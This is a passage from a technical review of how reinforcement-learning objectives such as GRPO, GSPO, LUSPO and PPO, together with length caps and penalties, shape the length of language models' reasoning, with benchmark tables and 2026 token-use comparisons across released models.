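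$$J_{\text{GSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\left(s_i\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\right)\right], \qquad s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/\ell_i}.$$

In GSPO, the ratio $s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The formula has no explicit average over tokens, but differentiating $s_i$ brings the exponent $1/\ell_i$ down as a factor, so each token's contribution to the gradient is again proportional to $\hat A_i/\ell_i$. GSPO therefore has the same length bias as GRPO.

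*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that clipping then upsets the balance between the two pressures. GSPO clips whole responses, and Zheng and colleagues set its limits at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. GSPO clipped about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did.

The upper limit is further from 1 than the lower one, a practice DAPO introduced so that the probability of rare tokens could rise more. Correct responses are clipped at the upper limit and wrong ones at the lower limit, so clipping removes more wrong responses. The update then consists mainly of correct responses, and dividing by length gives the short ones among them more weight. According to the paper, the bias is minor in GRPO, where contributions from correct and wrong responses roughly balance.

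A separate experiment supports the emphasis on clipping, although it measured learning rather than length. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed GSPO's weighting by $s_i$ but kept its clipping, and the learning curves with and without the weighting mostly overlapped.

The correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length:

$$J_{\text{LUSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\ell_i\,\min\left(s_i\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\right)\right].$$

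The factor $\ell_i$ in LUSPO's loss cancels the $1/\ell_i$ in the gradient. On validation problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 3,940 tokens after LUSPO training and 2,611 after GSPO. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct averaged 11,014 after LUSPO and 6,757 after GSPO. Accuracy was also higher with LUSPO. The smaller model averaged 41.3% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.3% with GSPO. The larger model scored 83.6% on AIME 2024 and 76.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 76.7% and 59.2% with GSPO.

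The paper credits the gains to longer responses, which give the model more room to explore. But multiplying by length also gives more weight to problems with long responses, which are often harder, and this could improve the policy regardless of response length.

The paper's comparison of GRPO and GSPO shows more clearly that length can change greatly with little change in accuracy. With the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and every other setting held constant, responses grew longer under GRPO and collapsed in length under GSPO. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 44.0% with GRPO and 43.6% with GSPO. LUSPO reached 45.6%.

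Settings outside the formula can also reverse the trend in length. Nohara and colleagues first used DAPO's default, which collects rollouts for 512 prompts and then updates on 32 prompts at a time, so later updates use rollouts from an outdated policy. Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses became shorter and its scores fell. When every update used fresh rollouts, length rose throughout training and scores remained stable.

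### Negative rewards in PPO

Fatemi and colleagues make a related argument about PPO, which doesn't compare responses within a group. PPO trains a second network to predict the final reward from the text so far. If $V(s_t)$ is the prediction before token $t$, each new token produces a surprise

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and the advantage of a token is a weighted sum of the surprises from that token onward, $\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \delta_{t+k}$. As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, while lower values reduce the noise and rely more on the network's predictions. A common choice is 0.95.

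The reward comes only at the end, so the main surprise is the last one, $R$, which is the reward minus the network's last prediction. It contributes $R$ to the advantage of the last token, $0.95R$ to the one before it, and so on. These contributions add up to about $R/(1-\lambda)$, or $20R$, in any response of more than about a hundred tokens. The implementation then averages over the response's $\ell$ tokens, which gives

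$$\text{loss} \propto -\frac{R}{\ell\,(1-\lambda)} + O\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\lambda}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in the prediction from one token to the next before the end. If $R$ is −0.5, the main term is 0.1 for a 100-token response and 0.01 for a 1,000-token one. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors long responses when rewards are negative and short ones when they are positive.

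The result assumes that the reward comes only at the end, that $\lambda$ is below 1, and that $R$ has the same sign as the reward, which means that the prediction network has not fully caught up. It also assumes that the loss averages over the response. Without that division, the main term would not depend on length, so much of the effect comes from the same departure from PPO's formula that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found in the five implementations.

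The guarantee is also weak for long responses, because the main term shrinks with length but the bound on the error doesn't. With $R = -0.5$ and 10,000 tokens, the main term is only certain to dominate if predictions change by less than 0.00005 per token.

Fatemi and colleagues tested this idea by training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response earned a reward of −0.5, whatever its length, yet responses grew longer as the loss fell. This is good evidence that an algorithm can lengthen reasoning without improving accuracy.

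To make responses shorter again, they propose a second phase of training on problems that the model solves at least occasionally. They applied it to two models distilled from R1, using PPO on only eight competition problems.

| Benchmark | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B length | 7B accuracy | 7B length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
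| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

Length fell by 36% to 68%, while accuracy fell by one to three points on every mathematics test and rose on the science and engineering questions of MMLU-STEM. Fatemi and colleagues chose model versions that gave short but reasonably accurate responses, so the table shows a favorable point in training. The results also don't specifically confirm their theory, because the covariance rule predicts the same shortening if correct responses to these problems were shorter than wrong ones.

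### Hard and easy problems

Difficulty affects length through these formulas because it determines the mix of positive and negative advantages. If $k$ of the $G$ responses in a GRPO group are correct, each correct response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. In a group of 16 with one correct response, that response gets +3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. With 15 correct responses, each gets +0.26 and the single wrong one gets −3.87. A rare success on a hard problem or a rare failure on an easy one therefore has a strong influence on length.

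Dividing by the standard deviation also gives very hard and very easy problems more influence over the batch. When 1 or 15 of 16 responses are correct, the positive advantages add up to 48% of what they would be with 8 correct, compared with 23% without the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias. This bias can make reasoning longer or shorter, depending on which responses succeed on those problems.

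When all the responses in a group are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, and only the KL penalty, if there is one, still affects training. Fatemi and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on four unsolvable problems, and its responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because shorter responses have a smaller KL penalty. PPO had made them longer in the same situation. DAPO avoids such groups by sampling until the batch contains only prompts with both correct and wrong responses, and adding this step raised its AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%.

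*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* infers that dividing the loss by response length makes responses longer when accuracy is low and shorter when it is high. A low success rate isn't enough on its own to make responses longer, because under GRPO each wrong answer then has a smaller negative advantage. The argument is more plausible for PPO, where a failed attempt at a hard problem can receive a negative reward even when every other attempt fails too.

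Occasional success seems to affect response length more than the number of failures does. Fatemi and colleagues trained on three sets of four AIME problems, which the model initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. Responses became shorter as accuracy rose on all three sets, under both PPO and GRPO. If length depended only on the number of negative rewards, responses on the hardest set would have become longer, because most of them were initially wrong.

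### Growth that remains after correction

Removing the division by length doesn't always stop responses from growing longer, and how much growth remains depends on the model. In the Dr. GRPO run with Qwen2.5-1.5B, responses still grew longer while the reward was rising. With a version of Llama-3.2-3B that had extra training on mathematical text, GRPO raised length and accuracy together. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this growth in length, so the researchers suspect that much of it came from the bias.

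The remaining growth can still take responses past the length at which they are most accurate. Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with DAPO's loss, which is averaged over all tokens, and no length penalty. On AIME 2024, its responses averaged more than 12,000 tokens and it scored 19.5%. A version trained with a length penalty averaged about 6,600 tokens and scored 24.7%. On the harder AIME 2025, however, accuracy rose with length across the versions they trained, from 13.3% to 21.5%.

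They also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. The most common answer was correct more often as responses got longer, even where the accuracy of single responses had levelled off or fallen, because a growing share of individual answers differed from the most common one.

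## How closely RL compute and reasoning length move together across models

Within a single training run, researchers can track RL compute and reasoning length step by step. Released models are harder to compare because they also differ in base model, training data and settings, and developers seldom publish how much RL compute they used.

### What RL adds at the same length

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord (2025) separates two ways in which RL raises a model's scores. The trained model may do better than its predecessor with the same number of tokens, and it may also make good use of many more tokens. Ord's main example is Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model. Ord compares it with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, often called Sonnet 3.6, which he assumes Anthropic started from.

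Let $S_0(\ell)$ be the older model's score with outputs of $\ell$ tokens, and $S_1(\ell)$ the reasoning model's. If the reasoning model normally writes a larger number of tokens, $L$, the total gain is

$$S_1(L) - S_0(\ell) = \big[S_1(\ell) - S_0(\ell)\big] + \big[S_1(L) - S_1(\ell)\big].$$

The first bracket is the policy effect at the older model's length, and the second is the length effect in the reasoning model. Ord estimated both from data that Anson Ho and Arden Berg collected at the research group Epoch AI. Sonnet 3.7's scores rise along a roughly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of tokens, and the older model lies slightly below that line. The first bracket is the vertical gap between the older model and the line, and the second is the rise in score along the line as outputs become about 30 times as long.

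| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer outputs | Share from longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The last row probably overstates the share of the gain that comes from length. Scores must stay between 0% and 100%, so the true trend must bend, and a straight line is a poor guide near the bottom of the scale. Ord found that with any S-shaped curve, the gain at the same length was still smaller than the gain from longer reasoning.

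Ho and Berg divided the gain about equally between RL and longer reasoning. They measured RL's contribution by switching off Sonnet 3.7's thinking, but even then it wrote about twice as much as the older model. Some of the gain they credited to RL therefore came from extra length.

Ord's split also depends on the order of the two steps. Reversing them would require the older model's score with outputs 30 times as long, and that model had no training in using that much text. The 82% therefore describes how much the extra tokens helped a policy that RL had taught to use them. It doesn't mean that a conventional model could get most of the gain by writing more.

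### The slopes in the o1 chart

For later models, Ord relies on a chart that OpenAI published when it launched o1 in September 2024. One panel plots accuracy on AIME against RL compute. The other plots it against inference compute, which the model uses to answer and which grows with reasoning length. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute.

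A factor of 100 is two factors of ten, so each tenfold increase in inference compute adds $b_I = 30$ points and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds $b_R = 16.5$. Multiplying RL compute by $F_R$ gives the same gain as multiplying inference compute by $F_I$ when

$$b_R \log_{10} F_R = b_I \log_{10} F_I, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F_R = F_I^{\,b_I/b_R}.$$

Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope. This gives an exponent of 2, so RL compute has to grow by the square of the factor for inference compute. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes 10,000 times as much RL compute, and matching the gain from about 3 times as much inference compute takes 10 times as much. These figures are sensitive to rounding the ratio of the slopes to one half. With slopes of exactly 30 and 16.5, the exponent is 1.82, and the 10,000-fold increase becomes about 4,300-fold.

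The inference slope has broader support than the RL slope. Sonnet 3.7's score rises at nearly the same rate on another version of AIME, as do the scores of several OpenAI models on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, although Ord notes that some models level off early or improve more slowly. The RL slope comes only from OpenAI's AIME curves. The second of these, from the launch of o3, rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, or 15.5 points for each factor of ten, which is close to the slope of the first.

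The RL panel does not show reasoning length. If o1's chains of thought grew during training, as R1-Zero's did, the RL slope includes some of the benefit of longer reasoning, and RL at a fixed length would help even less than the rule suggests.

Ord also checks the rule by comparing models at equal scores. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third as many tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 likewise matched o3's scores with about a third as many tokens on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software. Ord says this would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI has not published the actual increase, so the GPT-5 comparison can't confirm the rule.

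In these comparisons, the model with more RL needed less reasoning to reach a given score, even though RL also makes longer reasoning worthwhile. More RL compute can therefore make a new model's reasoning longer or shorter than its predecessor's, depending on how much of the improvement the developer uses to raise scores and how much to shorten responses.

Ord expected developers to keep lengthening reasoning, because RL would soon become too expensive to scale. In one illustration, the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 raises total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining amount, which is 5.5 times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's RL compute had matched its pretraining compute in July 2025.

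### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees with much of this argument, including that RL opens up new tasks largely by letting models make productive use of longer outputs. Harder tasks often need more steps, and more RL doesn't seem to fit more steps into a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token.

Epoch AI's reply disputes the 10,000-to-100 rule because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axes, the slopes rest on few points, and such trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The last two objections still stand. The first applies to *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the October 2025 web post that Epoch AI was answering, but not to Ord's later paper, which reproduces a version of the chart with relative compute figures on the axes. Those figures confirm the factor of 100.

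Epoch AI also argues that better methods can make RL more efficient. It cites experiments in which a newer training recipe had more than twice GRPO's slope on comparable benchmarks. If OpenAI's RL slope doubled and its inference slope stayed the same, the exponent in the formula would fall to about 1, and 100 times as much RL compute would improve performance about as much as 100 times as much inference compute. As Epoch AI acknowledges, the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they show that the ratio can change a great deal but don't establish its value for current models.

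The reply cites results on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million. Token use fell about ninefold in eight months, but the cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens are more expensive.

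This comparison measures how much text a model needs to reach a fixed score. It doesn't compare how much the two models write at the same setting, and it can't isolate the effect of RL, because GPT-5.2 differs from o4-mini in many other ways. Epoch AI notes that models are getting better at reasoning within a single forward pass, and that RL does not seem to be the cause. A model that can do more in each pass may need fewer written steps.

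Developers can train models to reason more concisely. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially less verbose between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

### Token use in late 2026

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs new models through a set of tests called the Intelligence Index and counts their output tokens. The counts are an imperfect measure of reasoning length, because they include final answers as well as chains of thought, and many of the tests are long tasks in which the model acts over many turns. The firm also sometimes changes the tests, so totals from different versions of the index are not comparable.

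The effort setting alone makes a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used 13.1 million tokens on the whole index at low effort and 143.7 million at maximum effort, an elevenfold range. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a range of about eightfold for Claude Opus 5 on a single benchmark of professional work. For OpenAI's main model of September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists these results:

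| Effort setting | Output tokens | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.3 million | 43 |
| Medium (default) | 18.2 million | 52 |
| High | 25.6 million | 55 |
| Extra high | 32.3 million | 55 |
| Maximum | 54.3 million | 57 |

Raising GPT-6 Astra's effort setting from low to medium adds 9 points and uses 77% more tokens, while going from high to maximum adds 2 points and more than doubles the tokens. OpenAI finished the model's RL training before anyone chose a setting, so the same amount of RL compute corresponds to reasoning lengths that differ by a factor of five. Medium is the default, so a typical user gets about a third as many tokens as at maximum effort.

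Models with equal scores can also differ greatly in output length. In September 2026, three models from different companies tied at 53 on the version of the index then in use. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that, at their highest settings, GPT-6 Astra averaged 27,000 output tokens per task and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 78,000. The firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports an average of 62,000 for Google's model.

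Token use has both fallen and risen between successive OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer tokens, and used a third as many on coding tasks. Some of the reduction came from taking fewer steps. On a benchmark of workplace tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 turns, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its rating was about 45 points lower, so the shorter runs may have hurt its performance. Later that month, GPT-6.1 Sol used roughly 10% to 30% more tokens than GPT-6 Sol and scored 4 points higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

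The direction changed again in November, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens for both models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives some independent support. Of the models it found that no other model beats on both score and token use, only Claude Fable 5.2 came from outside OpenAI.

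Token use has also moved in both directions across Anthropic's models. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 outscored Sonnet 4.5 by 4.3 percentage points with 48% fewer tokens, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. In 2026, with both models at maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5 and scored 4 points higher. Yet Fable 5.1 was also more efficient, since at one of its lower settings it could match or beat Fable 5's best score without using more tokens.

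Claude Fable 5.2, the highest scorer on the index in November, is among the most verbose models that Artificial Analysis has tested. According to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model generated 275 million tokens at maximum effort, while the median for comparable models was 72.8 million. It scored 65 and used about five times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57. Fable 5.1 generated 143.7 million tokens, but on an earlier version of the index, so the two Fable totals don't show whether Anthropic lengthened the reasoning again.

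Google has raised scores several times without much change in token use. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far higher than its predecessor with roughly the same number of tokens, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 123,000 output tokens per task, compared with 173,000 for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 9 points higher than Gemini 4 Argon at almost the same cost per task. Google charged the same standard prices for both, so their overall token use was probably similar.

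The next Gemini model, Neon, used more or fewer tokens than Carbon depending on the effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) found that Neon at extra-high effort used about 15% more output tokens than Carbon at high effort and scored 1 point higher. With both at high effort, Neon matched Carbon's score for less than half the cost. Its prices were 25% lower, so it must have used less than two-thirds as many tokens, weighting input and output tokens by price.

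Newer models therefore tend to need fewer tokens than older models to reach the same score, though at maximum effort some write more than their predecessors did. Reasoning length rises with RL compute within many training runs, but developers largely decide how it changes from one generation to the next. The evidence that they chose the length deliberately is strongest for effort settings and for Claude Sonnet 4. In other cases, shorter responses may be a side effect of a more capable base model or better training data.

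### The missing compute figures

Outsiders cannot directly measure the link across model generations because companies keep most RL compute figures secret. DeepSeek published the computing hours for R1-Zero, but OpenAI has released only relative RL compute for o1 and o3. Ord reports a widely held outside estimate that even o3's RL used much less compute than the roughly $10^{25}$ operations of pretraining. Ord infers the tenfold increase for GPT-5 from the model's token efficiency, and xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggests only a ratio between RL and pretraining compute.

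The evidence is no better for the models of late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model partly to a big bet on reinforcement learning, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed even the model's size. For Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models, outsiders have token counts or claims about efficiency, but no figures for RL compute. A safety researcher comparing two released models therefore can't assume that the one that reasons longer was trained with more RL.

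## Length penalties and caps during training

Researchers who train their own models can start from the same weights, run the same number of RL steps and change only how the reward depends on length, which outsiders comparing commercial models can't do. The resulting policies can differ in reasoning length by a factor of two or more.

The covariance rule shows how a length penalty works. Suppose the reward loses a fixed amount $\kappa$ for every token. The covariance of reward and length becomes

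$$\mathrm{Cov}(r - \kappa\ell,\ \ell) = \mathrm{Cov}(r, \ell) - \kappa\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell).$$

In the earlier example with a 200-token strategy and a 2,000-token one, the covariance is 48.6 and the variance of length is 291,600, so length stops growing when the per-token penalty $\kappa$ reaches 1/6,000. At that value, the penalty on the long strategy's 1,800 extra tokens is 0.3, which equals its expected gain in reward from higher accuracy (60% against 30%). Few developers use a flat per-token penalty. The main designs differ in which responses they penalize and in what they compare a response's length with.

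### Hard caps

The bluntest method is to cut off every rollout at a fixed length and score what remains. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, used the reward

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens of } y \text{ contain a correct final answer,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and stated the limit $L$ in the prompt during training.

In the divisibility problem, a cap of 200 tokens would take the reward away from rollout C, which is 300 tokens long. The covariance of reward and full length would fall from +40 to −2.5, so length would shrink instead of growing. A cap of 100 tokens would cut off both correct rollouts, and the model would learn nothing from the problem. A loose cap has little effect, because shortening a response that already fits doesn't increase its reward.

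Hou and colleagues lowered the limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000, to avoid starting with one that was too tight. They trained three models on 2,470 competition problems. From each run, they kept the version with the shortest responses among the versions that had lost no more than a tenth of their accuracy on two older AIME contests. The table gives average accuracy and response length on four mathematics benchmarks.

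| Model | Before | Cap of 4,000 | Cap of 2,000 | Cap lowered in stages to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 tokens | 58.2%, 5,232 | 56.9%, 4,650 | 57.4%, 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7%, 5,914 tokens | 64.0%, 4,037 | 61.7%, 3,429 | 63.2%, 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 tokens | 83.5%, 5,300 | 82.7%, 4,824 | 82.4%, 4,494 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B kept its accuracy with responses 65% shorter, but it had never been through RL, and ordinary RL tends to make such a model both more accurate and briefer. DeepScaleR and QwQ-32B had already been through RL, so they are a better guide to how a cap affects accuracy. DeepScaleR, which is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B after RL on mathematics, lost 2.5 points under the staged cap, and QwQ-32B lost 3.2.

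The training cap is also a poor predictor of how long a model's responses will be in use. After training with a cap of 2,000 tokens, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B still averaged 7,574 tokens on AIME 2024 when allowed up to 32,768. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can still reason deeply about hard problems. Another possibility is that the model learned little about such problems under the cap, because most of its rollouts on them scored zero.

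Training with a cap gives better results than stopping the original model early. When both versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had to answer MATH-500 problems after a set number of thinking tokens, the trained version matched the original's accuracy with about half as many tokens. The trained version also used far fewer phrases of hesitation and self-correction per 1,000 tokens, and slightly more phrases associated with calculation.

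The training algorithm may cause some of the accuracy loss seen with a cap. *DLER* (2025) combines plain truncation with a higher clipping limit, normalization of rewards over the whole batch, and the removal of prompts that lack a balanced mix of results. In a 450-step run on the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the full recipe shortened responses and recovered all the accuracy that batch-wise normalization alone had lost. One of the baselines in *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) uses a gentler cap, which adds a threshold below the hard limit and penalizes a response more the further it goes past that threshold.

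### Penalties on correct answers

A cap treats all correct answers below the limit alike. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, instead reward a correct answer according to how its length compares with that of other correct answers to the same prompt:

$$r_i = c_i\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_i - \mu}{s}\right)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

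$c_i$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct responses' lengths, and $\alpha$ ($0 \le \alpha < 1$) sets the strength of the penalty. If three correct responses are 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens long and $\alpha$ is 0.2, they earn about 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. A wrong response earns 0 at any length and a correct one earns more than $1-\alpha$, so a short wrong answer always earns less than a long correct one. Because $\mu$ is computed separately for each prompt, a problem that needs 10,000 tokens isn't penalized more than one that needs 500.

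Arora and Zanette trained two models distilled from R1 for 100 RL steps at each of several values of $\alpha$. With the 7-billion-parameter model, $\alpha = 0.1$ cut the average response on MATH-500 from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by one point. On AIME 2024, $\alpha = 0.2$ cut it from about 14,000 to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by two points. Some of the shortening would have happened without the penalty, since responses also became shorter with $\alpha = 0$. Compared with that unpenalized run, $\alpha = 0.2$ used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 22% fewer on AIME. With $\alpha = 0.4$, length fell quickly and accuracy dropped more, probably because the model had no time to adapt.

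The coefficient controls how strongly length is penalized but doesn't set a target length, so a developer can't tell in advance how long the responses will be. The penalty also doesn't weaken as lengths converge. Correct responses of 1,990, 2,000 and 2,010 tokens would earn the same rewards of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, even though the longest is only 20 tokens longer than the shortest.

Dividing advantages by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes this worse. If every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of length. Suppose they are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. Their mean is $1-\alpha/2$ and their standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest response has a normalized advantage of

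$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3},$$

whatever the value of $\alpha$. A penalty that was meant to be mild becomes as strong as a severe one. When Arora and Zanette tried this normalization, length and accuracy both fell sharply. Their own method subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts and leaves out the division.

### Lengths relative to the group

Kimi k1.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2025, learned from a reward that also takes the length of wrong answers into account. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, write it with an adjustable weight $\beta$:

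$$r_i = c_i + \beta\, b_i, \qquad \lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}, \qquad b_i = \begin{cases} \lambda_i & \text{if correct,} \\ \min(0, \lambda_i) & \text{if wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The length term depends on where a response's length falls between those of the shortest and longest responses in the group, $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$. If these are 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, a correct response gets a length term of +0.5 at 1,000 tokens, 0 at 2,000 and −0.5 at 3,000. A wrong response gets 0, 0 and −0.5 at the same lengths, so it gains nothing from being short but loses reward if it is longer than the midpoint. As long as $\beta$ is below 2, even the longest correct response receives a higher reward than any wrong one.

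Because the scale depends on the shortest and longest responses, one very long response can distort it. Adding a fourth response of 21,000 tokens would change the terms for the three correct ones to +0.5, +0.45 and +0.4, leaving little incentive to prefer 1,000 tokens to 3,000. In a group of nearly equal lengths, a difference of a few tokens produces the full range from +0.5 to −0.5, as in Arora and Zanette's design.

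Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared this reward with a hard cap and with a length target stated in the prompt, using the same competition problems and training setup. On seven decision-making tasks unrelated to mathematics, the cap shortened Qwen3-8B's chains of thought by 42% and the group-relative reward shortened them by 65%. The larger reduction from the group-relative reward makes sense, because it always favors shorter responses, while the cap doesn't penalize responses that already fit. The size of the gap depends on the cap's limit and the reward's weight.

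### Higher charges for easy problems

The Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), which Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, introduced, charges more per token when the model usually solves the problem:

$$r_i = c_i - \beta\,\ell_i\,\max\!\left(a, \tfrac{1}{G}\right),$$

where $a$ is the share of the group's $G$ responses that are correct. With $\beta = 0.0001$ and 16 responses, 2,000 tokens cost about 0.19 on a problem that the model solves 15 times and about 0.01 on one that it solves once. The reasoning is that a problem the model nearly always solves probably needs less work, whereas a hard one may justify more.

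The next table shows all four rewards for one group of six responses, one correct and one wrong at each of three lengths. The cap is 2,500 tokens, $\alpha$ is 0.2, the weight in the Kimi reward is 1, and $\beta$ in ALP is 0.0001.

| Response | Hard cap | Arora and Zanette | Kimi k1.5 | ALP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
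| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.15 |

With these settings, ALP treats correct answers exactly as Arora and Zanette's reward does. The only difference is that ALP also penalizes tokens in wrong answers.

Xiang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B with ALP for 100 steps. When evaluated with a 4,096-token limit, its average response on MATH-500 fell from 2,326 tokens to 646, while accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. On AIME problems, length fell from 3,906 tokens to 2,254 and accuracy rose from 22% to 24%. The limit favors the trained model on AIME, because the original's average of 3,906 tokens means that it reached the limit on most attempts. The trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on its hardest problems as on its easiest, compared with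 2.41 times for the original, so it learned to shorten its responses more on easier problems.

Total reasoning length fell to about half, but the number of phrases associated with checking and backtracking fell more, to a little over a third.

ALP measures difficulty by how often the current policy succeeds at its current length. If a model solves a problem every time because it works carefully for 8,000 tokens, ALP counts the problem as easy and penalizes those tokens at the highest rate. The penalty also has no upper bound. With $\beta = 0.0001$ and 15 of 16 responses correct, a correct response that is about 10,700 tokens longer than the wrong one earns a lower reward than the wrong one.

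### When penalties cause collapse

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (June 2026) reported what happens when training with a length penalty goes on for longer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for up to 1,200 steps, changing only the reward between runs. The results below are for MATH-500.

| Reward | Step | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 88.8% | 5,553 |
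| Correctness only | 1,000 | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Flat charge on all responses | 400 | 86.8% | 3,279 |
| Flat charge on all responses | 1,200 | 68.0% | 561 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, first run | 1,200 | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, second run | 1,200 | 59.6% | 591 |
| ACOER | 1,200 | 88.4% | 2,134 |

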